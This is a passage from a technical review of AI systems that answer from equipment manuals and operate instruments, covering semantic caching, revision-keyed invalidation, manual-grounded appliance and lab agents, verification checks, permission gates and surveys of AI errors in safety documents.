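Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, replaced the single threshold with a rule that the system learns for each stored question. It sometimes runs the model anyway and checks whether the stored answer would have matched. From these checks, it estimates the chance p that the stored answer is right at a given similarity, using an S-shaped curve and a deliberately pessimistic fit. If it runs the model with probability q and counts the model's new answer as right, the overall chance of a right answer is q + (1 − q)p. To keep errors within a limit δ, it needs

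q ≥ ((1 − δ) − p) / (1 − p)

If the error limit is 1% and a stored answer has a 95% chance of being correct, the system has to run the model at least 80% of the time. If that chance is 99% or higher, the system can always reuse the stored answer.

In tests on chat, search and classification prompts, vCache stayed within its limits. Compared with fixed thresholds, it made up to 6 times fewer errors or reused up to twice as many answers. *MVR-cache* (2026), a later method that represents each question with several embeddings, kept the same kind of limit and increased the share of reused answers by up to 37%.

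The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model answers afresh, so the error rate among reused answers can be much higher. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* that vCache reused answers for only 3.5% of search questions at a limit of 1%. Across three sets of questions, its actual error rate was 12 to 55% of the limit. If that range holds for the search questions, 3 to 16% of the reused answers were wrong.

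A cached answer also counts as right if it matches what the model would output now. If the model misreads a table the same way every time, the cache will appear to make no errors. The guarantee assumes that questions are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change. A new revision of the manual breaks this assumption, because an answer that passed every earlier check can become wrong.

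Cui and colleagues tested several caches on five streams of questions, two of which changed over time, with three error limits for each stream. A fixed threshold of 0.97 stayed within the limit in 9 of the 15 combinations, and in the worst case it made ten times the permitted errors. vCache stayed within the limit in 14 combinations. Their own system, Surplus, did so in all 15, partly because it keeps checking a random sample of the answers it would otherwise reuse. Another method set its threshold using the first tenth of a changing stream and made 11 to 13 times the permitted errors.

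These caches work best when people ask the same things often. vCache doesn't reuse an answer until it has at least four checks for that stored question. A company may get a question about one fitting's torque only twice a year, so the cache would save little on the obscure values for which documentation matters most.

### Notes that an agent writes for itself

An agent can save a summary of a manual, a working procedure or a symbolic model of the machine, then use it instead of rereading the text. A note that combines several passages can let the agent skip many steps and avoid some errors. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested stored results on questions that require several linked facts. Some of the facts changed during the test, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy still rose from 37.9% to 64.8% because the system checked each stored result and retired those that had become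 unreliable.

Many agents decide whether to trust a note by counting successes and failures. This is a poor way to detect a revision that affects only some answers. Suppose a note was right 95% of the time and is now right 75% of the time. If each success adds a point and each failure removes one, the note still gains 0.5 points per use on average, so its score keeps rising. Such counters left about half of 156 outdated notes in use at the end of one test, compared with 2% for a rule that weighted failures properly.

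For that drop in accuracy, a failure should count about seven times as much as a success. A good note then gains an average of 0.6 points per use, and an outdated one loses 1.0. Zhou and colleagues calculated that this weighting would detect the drop after about 41 uses, which means roughly ten wrong answers, far too many for a pressure setting. Someone also has to discover that each answer was wrong, and with equipment they may find out through an accident.

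Deleting a note when a fact it relies on changes is much faster. When the system was notified of every large change, it gave no outdated answers. When some notifications were missing, adding the weighted detector cut outdated answers 9- to 12-fold compared with deletion alone.

These tests used a database of edited facts, so they don't show how well an agent summarises a manual. A summary might give the right torque but leave out the serial numbers it applies to. Each note should therefore list the passages and revisions it came from, and the agent should return to the original text before a step that depends on an exact value.

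### Keys and deletion

A cache stores each result under a key and uses that key to retrieve it. For equipment manuals, the key should contain the revision of every document used, plus the model, serial range and software version that the applicability check already uses.

| Stored item | Also include in the key | Reuse for a hazardous step |
|---|---|---|
| Passage text | Section and language | Yes, after checking the revision |
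| Key-value cache | AI model version and exact preceding text | Yes, if the shared beginning is identical |
| Finished answer | AI model version and task | No |
| Agent's notes | Source passages and task | Only to find the original text |

For the invented K200, an answer based on Revision C has "Revision C" in its key. From 1 July 2025, the software looks only for Revision D, so it can't return the old answer even if the deletion fails. The key must record the revision that the model used, not the one that is current when it finishes. Otherwise, an answer that the model started from Revision C just before the change could be stored under Revision D.

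A new revision should then trigger four steps:

1. The software updates the validity dates in the document record.
2. It finds every stored item that lists the old revision as a source, including answers and notes that also draw on other documents.
3. It deletes those that no longer apply to any machine.
4. It rebuilds the passage index and any preloaded manual from the new text.

The third step spares instructions that older machines still need, or that stay valid until the new revision takes effect.

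If the system deletes its stored copy within a delay D of each revision, the share of outdated reads is about r × D, where r is the revision rate. With four revisions a year and a delay of one hour, that is 0.05%. Revision notices can get lost, so the system should also refresh its copies regularly. If 5% of notices go missing, a 30-day refresh would add about 0.8% outdated reads, while a daily refresh would add less than 0.03%.

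Exact keys prevent the mix-up between the K200 and the K300, but matching questions by similarity is still unsafe within one machine. "What is the minimum oil pressure?" and "What is the maximum oil pressure?" have the same model and revision and nearly the same wording. Under the penalties given earlier, even a 3% chance of returning the wrong answer lowers the expected score by 0.6 points per reused answer. For steps that involve pressure, voltage, lifting, moving parts or isolation from power, the system should therefore read the current page and write a new answer each time. It should treat unclassified steps as hazardous.

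## Agents that operate equipment from its manual

An agent that operates a machine must find the right page of the manual and then carry out what it says. If the manual gives a pressure setting of 8 bar, the agent must work out which control changes the setting, how far to move it and whether the machine responded. It can get any of these wrong even when it has found the right page, and a technician may not be there to notice.

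### Turning documentation into commands

Equipment that accepts written commands is the easiest for an agent to operate, because the documentation gives the exact text to send. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an early agent that operates such equipment. Its planner, GPT-4, can issue four commands: search the web, run Python code, search the documentation and run an experiment.

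One of its instruments was the Opentrons OT-2, a robot that moves liquids between small wells and takes its instructions as a Python program. The researchers put the "Getting Started" page of the documentation in the prompt and let the planner find the other sections through embedding search. The planner then used what it found to write a program for the robot.

In the hardest test, Coscientist had to carry out two chemical reactions using a heater-shaker, an attachment released after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could hardly have known its commands from memory. Coscientist looked up the reactions online, calculated the volumes and wrote a program, but got the name of one heater-shaker command wrong. It then searched the documentation, corrected the name and ran the program successfully. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction. People moved the plates by hand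 but made none of the decisions.

A wrong command name usually does little harm, because software normally rejects a command it doesn't recognise. But if Coscientist had used the right command with the wrong temperature, the robot would probably have carried it out.

Coscientist also wrote commands for Emerald Cloud Lab, a remotely operated laboratory with its own programming language, which GPT-4 could not write from memory. The documentation search found the right functions in every case tried. For one function, a second GPT-4 model summarised the documentation, and the planner wrote code that the laboratory ran on a caffeine sample. The code worked, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample, a fault that can make a measurement invalid even when the commands are valid.

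The laboratory's own software determined several of the settings for that run. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, argue that results like these should be credited to the whole system unless someone tests the parts separately. Coscientist shows that documentation can supply a command the model does not remember, but a few successful runs give little evidence of how often this would work.

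### Learning from operators at an X-ray instrument

In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025) tested agents on an X-ray microscope at the Advanced Photon Source and on a robot arm that makes thin polymer films. The agents' prompt already includes the operating commands, the station layout and a task description, so they don't search a manual for commands.

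According to comments in these files, a positive value for one motor moves the beam outboard, and the first motor named in a scan command is the outer loop. An agent that guessed either detail from memory could run a valid scan of the wrong area without getting an error message.

The agents can also take settings from a scientific paper. For one film, they extracted a coating temperature of 90 °C and a speed of 1 mm per second from a PDF. The system requested human approval of the code before running it.

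The agents had more trouble getting the order of the steps from documents. The researchers gave them the robot arm's basic commands but withheld its ready-made routines, as a manual might list every control without explaining the procedure. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could still move a vial, but every model did much worse on longer tasks. The agents did better when operators corrected them and the system stored the corrections for later sessions.

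The system stores each correction with an embedding and retrieves the corrections most similar to a new task. To avoid duplicates, it skips a new correction that closely resembles a stored one. This could also discard a correction that differs from a stored one by only one number, because their embeddings would be nearly identical.

Teaching helped less when the agents had to read positions from images. It helped them call the right function but not find the right spot. OpenAI's o3 was the only model that found the right spot consistently, although it also invented commands on simple tasks. Each X-ray task had only four trials per model, so small differences between models mean little.

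Agents have since gone into use at the same beamline, according to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026). People still choose the scientific target. In one example, a user asks for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary visible in earlier images. The agent fits a line to the boundary, calculates its centre and sends one scan command. Written instructions can describe how to search for a feature, but the agent has to get the coordinates from the images.

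### How ApBot builds a model of an appliance

Most household appliances have buttons and dials instead of a command language. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals*, describe ApBot, which uses GPT-4o to turn a manual into a small program that predicts what each control will do. They define an appliance as

M = ⟨S, A, T, G⟩

where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, T gives the state that follows each action, and G is the set of states that satisfy the user's request. ApBot works in four stages:

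1. **Reading the manual.** GPT-4o lists the appliance's variables, such as power and fan speed, with their possible values. It then lists the actions and their effects. A "Menu" button goes straight to a fixed state, while a "+" button moves a value by one step. GPT-4o also groups actions into procedures, such as setting a cooking programme. Automatic checks look for faults such as a variable that no procedure changes, and GPT-4o gets up to three more attempts.
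2. **Matching actions to controls.** Three programs search a photograph of the control panel for distinct regions, buttons and printed labels. AI models remove false matches and assign an action to each control. If an action has no matching control, ApBot drops it, and every task that needs it fails.
3. **Running the task.** GPT-4o turns the request into target values and picks the procedures. Ordinary code then calculates the button presses. Going from 1 to 5 takes four presses of "+", for example.
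4. **Correcting the model.** After each procedure, ApBot compares the actual value with the predicted one. If they differ, it keeps operating the control until a value repeats, then rewrites the rule and plans again.

Suppose ApBot predicts that one button press will change a fan from low to high, but the fan goes to medium. It keeps pressing, detects high, low and medium again, and learns the order of the speeds. One more press then sets the fan to high.

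This kind of exploration is suitable only where every setting the agent might pass through is safe. It is harmless on a fan, but on a compressor the agent could raise the pressure past the tank's limit before learning what the button does.

#### What each part contributes

The test used 30 simulated appliances, five each of six types, with ten instructions for each appliance. The instructions set one variable on a dehumidifier and up to six on a washing machine. An attempt succeeded only if every requested value was right. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column is the average over all 300 instructions.

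| System | Dehumidifier | Microwave | Bread maker | Washing machine | All six types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ApBot | 98 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 93 |
| Without the appliance model | 98 | 76 | 58 | 56 | 75 |
| GPT-4o choosing from matched actions | 96 | 32 | 34 | 52 | 60 |
| Without code to calculate presses | 84 | 32 | 46 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-4o working from the image | 80 | 22 | 22 | 32 | 40 |
| Without correction | 84 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

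Performance fell most when correction was removed. GPT-4o never built a model of a bread maker or washing machine good enough to complete a task without feedback. Overall, this version scored 36%, compared with 60% when GPT-4o simply chose one matched action at a time and saw the result. A detailed plan from a single reading of the manual was therefore less reliable than a simpler method with feedback.

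Success also fell from 93% to 52% when GPT-4o handled the button presses instead of code. Once the current value, the target and the step size are known, the rest is arithmetic, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

Every version had the manual, so these results don't show how much the manual helped. The researchers also built the simulators from the manuals, so an outdated manual could not cause a failure. The feedback was a text message giving the correct value. In a smaller test with images of displays from three other appliances, ApBot succeeded on 27 of 30 instructions and GPT-4o on 25, which is nearly the same.

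The researchers analysed 18 failures. Fifteen (83.3%) were modelling errors, mostly ambiguous goals or mistakes that persisted despite the automatic checks. Those checks can catch a missing variable, but a rule with a plausible but incorrect step size could pass them. The other three failures came from matching an action to the wrong control, often on touch panels where the buttons have no visible edges. For ApBot, understanding the manual was a bigger problem than seeing the buttons, at least with clear photographs.

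### What happens without the manual

*CheckManual* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same system with and without a manual. The researchers started with 182 digital models of appliances. GPT-4o invented a function for each button, knob and lever, and people checked these functions. One model could become several appliances with different functions, so there were 369 appliances in all, with 1,107 manuals and 1,464 tasks of up to 18 steps.

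A model can't remember what an invented knob does, but it can guess from the knob's appearance and from similar appliances. The condition without a manual therefore measures guesswork more than memory, though answering from memory about an obscure machine may also be mostly guesswork.

A simulated robot hand had to carry out each task, and the task counted as failed if the robot made any mistake in the procedure. In one version, the robot had only its camera and the manual. In another, it also had a CAD model, a digital description of the appliance's shape and moving parts. The task counts were calculated from the percentages.

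| Information besides the camera | With the manual | Without the manual |
|---|---|---|
| No CAD model | 2.87% (42 tasks) | 0.55% (8 tasks) |
| CAD model | 2.39% (35 tasks) | 1.37% (20 tasks) |

The manual made success about five times as likely without a CAD model (42 tasks against 8) and 1.7 times as likely with one (35 against 20). The first difference is too large to be chance, but the second is less certain. The two rows use different methods of moving the hand, so they don't show that a CAD model is harmful.

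For one type of appliance, the manual didn't help when the robot had a CAD model. The success rate was 11.4% with the manual and 14.3% without it. These rates are consistent with four and five successes out of 35, so the difference could easily be luck. For some appliances, common sense alone also produced many correct plans. For another type, 48% of plans were correct without the manual, compared with 60% with it.

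Even with the manual, the robot failed more than 97% of the tasks, partly because it had trouble physically carrying out its plans. A better manual would improve the plans but would not help the robot grip a knob. In a separate planning test that required no movement, GPT-4o produced a fully correct plan for 20.7% of tasks. If its plans were equally good in the manual-only version, the robot completed only about 14% of the correct ones (2.87%/20.7%).

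### Real manuals and complete plans

*RealAppliance* (Gao, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses real manuals, in several languages, for 100 appliances. The researchers built a working simulation of each appliance and wrote 979 tasks averaging 7.57 steps. The manuals were probably easier than most, because they chose ones of moderate length with clear descriptions.

The benchmark scores each stage separately. These are the approximate ranges for GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

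| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Finding the relevant manual pages (precision and recall) | 78–90% |
| Writing a fully correct plan | 1.0–2.7% |
| Locating a part in the image (average precision) | 3–9% |
| Choosing the next action after a disturbance | 16–32% |
| Completing the whole process | 0% |

The models found most of the relevant pages but rarely turned them into a correct plan. The open-weight GLM-4.5V had the best planning score, at 2.68%. Better search could have helped only a little.

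Gao and colleagues found three main types of error in the plans: the wrong kind of action, the wrong part and missing steps. The scoring may overstate how serious some errors of the first type are, because models had to choose from a fixed list of actions with exact parameters. A plan failed if it used "Set" for a knob where the list required "Rotate", though a person would probably understand either. Choosing the wrong part or leaving out a step is a mistake in any format.

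ApBot wrote correct plans for only 2.1% of these tasks, although it had succeeded on 93% in its own test. The new test required a complete plan in advance, so ApBot could not use the feedback it depends on. But it had succeeded on 36% in its own simulators even without correction, so the real manuals and the strict format probably made the task harder too.

### How step errors compound

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent can't correct mistakes, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

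P(success) = pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 15% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 40% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right fails about a third of eight-step tasks. It would need to get about 99.4% of steps right to complete 95% of those tasks. A question-answering score of 95% is therefore much less reassuring when an agent has to act on eight answers in a row.

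But compounding errors don't fully explain the RealAppliance results. If errors were independent, a success rate of 2.68% on tasks averaging 7.57 steps would imply about 62% accuracy per step, and GLM-4.5V would have completed about 21% of the steps before its first mistake. Its actual completion rate was 3.7%. The errors must have clustered, probably because a model that misunderstood the appliance or the action format got nearly everything wrong from the start.

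Feedback can make an agent more reliable by letting it correct its errors. If the agent notices and corrects a share c of them, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls to (1 − p)(1 − c), where p is the accuracy per step. With 95% accuracy and 80% of errors corrected, that is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, and the success rate over eight steps rises from 66% to 92%. This works only for errors that the agent can see and undo, such as a fan set too high, and not for damage such as a burst tank.

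### Results from 2026

In *Scaling Manual-Grounded Appliance Manipulation with Data Synthesis and Unified Planning*, Long, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to operate appliances from their manuals. They collected 2,120 manuals and had people label the parts and check how each control changes the appliance's state. From these they generated more than 53,000 tasks with step-by-step plans. They also added disturbances, such as a knob turned to the wrong angle, along with the action needed to recover.

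The trained model, AppliancePlan, has only 7 billion parameters but wrote fully correct plans for 31.36% of the RealAppliance tasks, compared with 2.68% for the best earlier model. Its training used the same list of actions as the benchmark, so some of the gain probably came from learning the format. But it also succeeded 40% of the time with a real robot on six household appliances, compared with 3.33% for GPT-5. Training on other manuals therefore seems to help a model use new ones, though AppliancePlan still failed most of the time.

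GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on laboratory tasks in which an agent uses a robot to take measurements. The agents solved 96 to 100% of the tasks when they received the instrument readings, but 0 to 48% of the same tasks when they had to operate the apparatus and obtain the readings themselves. Most of the difficulty evidently lay in getting the data. A manual can explain which control to use, but the agent still has to find that control on the bench and read the display.

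*Labference* (2026) separates choosing an operation from carrying it out. In its weighing test, a robot adds weights to a balance until it reaches a target. If the target is 200 g and the balance reads 150 g, the right choice is to add 50 g. If a weight misses the pan, the robot has to go by the reading rather than assume the weight was added. A system controlled by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. Models trained to turn camera images directly into movements sometimes moved the wrong weight successfully, an error that a score counting only successful movements would have missed.

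An agent that operates an instrument through a screen doesn't have to grip anything, but it still has to perform actions in the right order. *LabOSBench* (2026) simulates such screens and notes that, unlike ordinary web forms, each instrument has its own controls and logic. An agent may need to finish one step before the next becomes available, so general experience with software is a poor substitute for that instrument's manual.

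Agents also need to know what to do when an instrument fails. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) gives every agent the same instructions for 37 tasks. The instructions forbid fabricated data. When an error occurs, the agent is told to record the message, diagnose the problem, retry with small changes and report the cause if the problem remains. Like the status line for failed searches, this gives the agent an acceptable alternative to inventing a result. Retrying a failed measurement is reasonable, but retrying a command is less so if it may already have moved something.

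### Testing for laboratory safety

An agent can complete a task correctly and still put someone in danger, for example by heating a flask beside an open bottle of solvent. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 164 laboratory tasks, using camera views from a robot. The tasks draw on OSHA's laboratory rules and the international system of chemical hazard symbols. Each task belongs to one of four safety tiers, from harmless work that the agent may do alone to serious violations that it must refuse.

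The models answered multiple-choice questions and open questions. In the open questions, they had to identify the hazards and plan safe actions themselves. The table gives scores in percent, and the last column covers the two most dangerous tiers.

| Tested | Multiple choice | Open questions | Plans that passed | Risk judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 94.5 |
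| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 77.1 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 74.9 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 32.9 | 70.0 |

The models' scores were on average 32.0% lower on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, while people's scores barely changed. A multiple-choice question can name the hazard among its options, but an agent working at a bench has to notice it unprompted. Likewise, an agent may retrieve a manual's warning about pressurised containers and still not recognise that the container in front of it is pressurised.

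When the models misjudged tasks in the two most dangerous tiers, they nearly always underestimated the risk. GPT-5.2 underestimated it in about a third of these tasks and Gemini 3 Pro in about 23%, compared with 5.5% for people. In these tasks the agent should either stop and alert someone or refuse outright, so underestimating the risk could lead it to carry on.

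## Checking an answer before anyone acts on it

A wrong pressure setting does no damage until a technician or an agent applies it, so there is time to check it first. A program, a second model or a person can check it, but each will miss some kinds of error. The example here is again the invented K200 compressor, whose current manual, Revision D, sets the pressure switch at 8 bar. The superseded Revision C set it at 10 bar.

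### Checking the citation

A citation shows the technician where to look, but the cited page may not support the claim. The model often writes the citation along with the rest of the answer and can get either wrong. Suppose it answers "10 bar" and cites page 41 of Revision D, but that page gives 8 bar. Software can confirm that Revision D has a page 41 and that the search returned it, but neither check would catch the mismatch.

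These tests are still worth running, because they take almost no effort and catch citations to pages that don't exist or that the model never received. They work best when citations have a fixed format. Ha and Islam blame their two incomplete tool lists on the lack of a fixed template for GPT-4.1's answers. If citations had separate fields for the document, revision, page and step, software could also compare the revision with a list of current documents.

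### Checking each claim against its passage

A support check divides an answer into claims and compares each one with the retrieved text, usually with the help of a second language model. A common score is

faithfulness = V / S

where V is the number of claims that the text supports and S is the total number of claims. If the answer gives 10 bar and cites Revision D, it should fail. If it gives 10 bar and cites Revision C, it passes, because the old page does give 10 bar. The compressor would still end up 2 bar too high, and only a check of the validity dates would prevent that.

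The checker can also reject good answers. In *SEBRAG*, Signé, Belkacem and colleagues (2025) tested two models on questions about a light aircraft's maintenance manual and had another language model judge whether the text supported the answers. One question asked how to move the aircraft on the ground. Both models answered correctly with all three methods, but the judge marked three of the six answers as fabricated. A second checker, HHEM, a model trained to estimate whether two texts are consistent, scored all six at least 0.93 out of 1.

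An example with invented numbers shows how much such a check can help. Out of 100 answers, 92 are right, 5 give a value that the cited page doesn't support, and 3 accurately repeat a superseded page. The checker catches 80% of the unsupported answers but also flags 10% of the supported ones. On average, it holds back 13.5 answers and releases 3.7 wrong ones. With the earlier penalties of 20 for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention, the expected loss falls from 1.6 to about 0.9 per question.

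The check is therefore worth running, but 2.7 of the 3.7 remaining errors come from superseded pages, which it isn't designed to detect. About two thirds of its warnings are false alarms, so technicians may learn to ignore them.

Software can check a number in an answer, such as "8 bar", by searching for it on the cited page, without using a second model. A wrong answer would still pass if the page gave 8 bar for a different switch, so this search should only supplement the support check. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a maintenance system that uses fixed rules to suppress unsupported conclusions. Rules are more predictable than a model's judgement, but someone has to anticipate each kind of error. The paper reports that the system works reliably in live maintenance systems, but it relies on case studies, which are weaker evidence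 than a comparison of results with and without the rules.

### Copying the manual word for word

A system can prevent rewording errors by copying the answer from the manual. In the method that Signé and colleagues propose, the model outputs a document label and the positions of the first and last words to copy, instead of writing the answer itself. A program then extracts the text. For example, if a user asks what an aircraft is for, the model should select words 149 to 153 of the passage, which read "sporting, recreation and tourist flying".

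Models often fail to mark exactly where a piece of text starts and ends. When the researchers gave them the exact text to locate, Llama 3.3 70B selected it correctly 3% of the time, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size did so 6% of the time. Numbering every word in the passage raised these rates to 59% and 76%, but the better model still chose a wrong start or end in about a quarter of cases. In a maintenance manual, a selection that is off by one word could omit "not" from a warning or the unit from a pressure. Newer models would probably do better.

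The main test used 100 questions, which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from the manual and people then checked. The table compares freely written answers with copied ones. "Perfect" search means the researchers made sure the right passage was among the five retrieved. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Search | Model | Answer | Word overlap with reference | Support, model as judge | Support, HHEM |
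|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Llama 70B | Written | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary | Llama 70B | Copied | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary | DeepSeek 70B | Written | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary | DeepSeek 70B | Copied | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Perfect | Llama 70B | Written | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Perfect | Llama 70B | Copied | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Perfect | DeepSeek 70B | Written | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
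| Perfect | DeepSeek 70B | Copied | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Copying raised the HHEM support scores in every comparison, but Llama's answers then matched the reference answers less well, and DeepSeek's small gains in word overlap could be due to chance. A sentence copied from the manual is fully supported even if it is about the wrong fuel line, so better support scores don't mean that the copied answers were right more often.

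The support scores also show how unreliable the checkers are. Text copied from a passage can hardly contradict it, so a perfect checker should give it nearly full marks. With perfect search, the model acting as judge rated copied answers slightly lower than written ones. It also gave only 0.91 to 0.95 to answers from two much smaller models that can only select text. A false alarm rate of around 10%, as in the invented example, therefore seems realistic.

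Copying can also leave out a condition. The sentence about the aircraft's uses also limits it to daytime flights under visual flight rules, but the expected answer stops just before that limit. A system could likewise copy a torque value and omit the next few words, which restrict it to dry threads. Copying the whole step with its cautions would be safer than copying the shortest phrase that answers the question.

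Signé and colleagues point out two other gaps in their method. It can't yet combine extractions from several passages, which it would need to do when an answer is spread over them. It also can't abstain, so if the search misses the right page, the model still has to copy something.

### Sending the technician to the official page

*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) describes a system that finds the maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO) procedure but leaves the technician to read it in the airline's certified viewer. The system computes each embedding from the chapter headings and the task title, such as "Landing Gear", "Brake System", "Gear Brake" and "Removal". It leaves out the text of the procedure, which changes more often than the titles.

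A language model then reranks the 50 best matches. It receives only titles, headings and task numbers, and it may output only a list of positions. If the list is invalid, the software uses the embedding ranking instead. The model can therefore put the wrong task first, but it can't change a torque value. An old search index won't lead the technician to old instructions either, as long as the airline keeps its viewer current.

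Jo tested the search with 49,643 queries that GPT-4o wrote for 8,229 Boeing 737 tasks, some with deliberate typing errors. With Llama 3.3 70B as the reranker, the right task came first for 79% of queries and was in the top five for 92%. Embeddings alone reached 61% and 85%. The top result was still wrong for about one query in five, so the technician has to choose carefully from the results. That can be difficult when the list includes both "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal". Jo found that the search often failed on tasks with nearly identical titles but different steps, which can't be distinguished in an index of titles.

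Ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline also tried the system in 197 searches. The right task was in the top ten results for 96% of English queries and 86% of Korean ones. Searching and opening the page to confirm the task took 18 seconds on average. The technicians estimated that their usual method takes experienced staff about 6 minutes and juniors about 15.

The real saving is probably smaller, because the participants reworded the official title of a task and so already knew which procedure they wanted. A technician who has only a symptom could open a plausible but wrong procedure and follow it exactly.

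The system also shows a preview, which a vision-language model extracts from the PDF. Across 40 manuals, the extracted text had an average character error rate of 1.85%, or about one error in every 54 characters. Many of these errors may be harmless, but one could change a digit in a pressure limit. The technician should therefore use the preview only to choose a task, but take every value from the official page.

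### Limiting what an agent may start

An agent can act without anyone opening the manual, so the check has to happen between the agent and the machine. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues built such a check for an instrument that separates chemical mixtures and identifies their components by mass (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026). Chemists prepared 28 samples to compare six oxidants, each in four amounts, for making a dye. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 chose the order of the measurements and interpreted the results.

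The agent can read project records, search the literature, analyse data and request measurements, but it can't send commands to the instrument. Before it starts, a researcher approves the objective, the measurement method, the injection volume, the permitted samples and the maximum number of injections. The researcher also has to switch on the agent's permission to run. Each request then goes through four checks:

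1. The agent's own software compares the request with the approved limits and method, and checks the permission switch and the emergency stop.
2. The laboratory server confirms that the sample exists and that the user has access to the project, then creates a record of the measurement.
3. A program on the instrument's computer checks its own list of approved methods, whether the instrument is free and whether the queue has room.
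4. After submission, the software checks whether the run failed to start.

In the main trial, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| The set of measurements already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet given permission to run | 1 |
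| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

When the software rejected the unauthorised request, the agent posted it for the researcher to review. Later the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. Its ranking of the oxidants matched that of a scripted analysis, and organic chemists confirmed its interpretation of the measurements.

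These refusals prevented duplicate work and conflicts over the instrument, not accidents. The agent never requested an unapproved method, so the trial didn't test the check that matters most for a hazardous setting. Liu and colleagues also didn't test the emergency stop, and they note that none of the checks assesses whether an experiment is chemically dangerous.

The trial also showed how people can get around the limits. The researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went directly into the record without the usual approval. This did no harm in the trial, but a factory that relies on approved limits needs a quick and proper way to change them, or its staff will probably bypass approval too.

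For the K200, a similar program could reject any setting above 8 bar. It would block 10 bar and 12 bar whether the error came from the model's memory, an old edition or another machine's manual. It would still accept 6 bar, which is wrong but within the limit. Someone also has to update the limit with each revision, because a program still using the Revision C limit would accept 10 bar.

### Whether people check the answer

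Citations and official pages help only if people open them. The technicians in Jo's study opened them, but doing so was part of the procedure, so the study doesn't show what they would do with an aircraft waiting to depart. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) examined about 250 cases of AI in regulated industries, including maintenance. *UK examines AI in workplace safety* (HSE Review, 2025) reports that people surveyed for the HSE's study named overreliance on AI as a risk because it could make employees less attentive.

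In a March 2026 survey of 1,008 safety professionals by VelocityEHS, a safety software company, 70% trusted AI-generated insights to inform their decisions, according to The Safety Mag's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption*. They may still check those insights first, so the figure doesn't show how many would act on an unchecked answer.

#### The TRADESAFE survey

In September 2026, TRADESAFE, a US company that sells lockout devices and other safety equipment, surveyed 514 workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades about errors in safety documents written with AI. It published the results on October 6, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026). The survey covers written procedures rather than answers to technicians' questions, but both need someone to check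 them.

Tilo's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports that, of the 399 people who knew how their employer produces safety documents, 51% said it uses generative AI to help write them. Among company leaders, 74% reported independent review before use, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Leaders may be assuming that a check takes place when it doesn't. But some of these groups are probably small, and a person who doesn't report a review may not know about one. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) carefully states that 77% of safety professionals "do not report" independent review.

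The survey asked whether people had personally seen an AI-generated safety document with a fault such as an outdated requirement, a vague instruction or a missing hazard step, and 36% said yes. The question combines minor faults with dangerous ones, and documents written by people can contain vague instructions too. If the 36% refers to the whole sample, it is about 185 people, nearly as many as the roughly 203 who said their employer uses AI for these documents, so some respondents may have been guessing which documents AI had written.

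One in five respondents reported an adverse outcome linked to an AI error. Near misses were the most common, at 11%, followed by minor injuries at 7% and serious injuries at 3%. If those percentages are also of the whole sample, about 15 people reported serious injuries. The respondents judged the cause themselves, and several could have described the same accident. The survey is a reason to investigate, but it can't show how often AI errors injure people.

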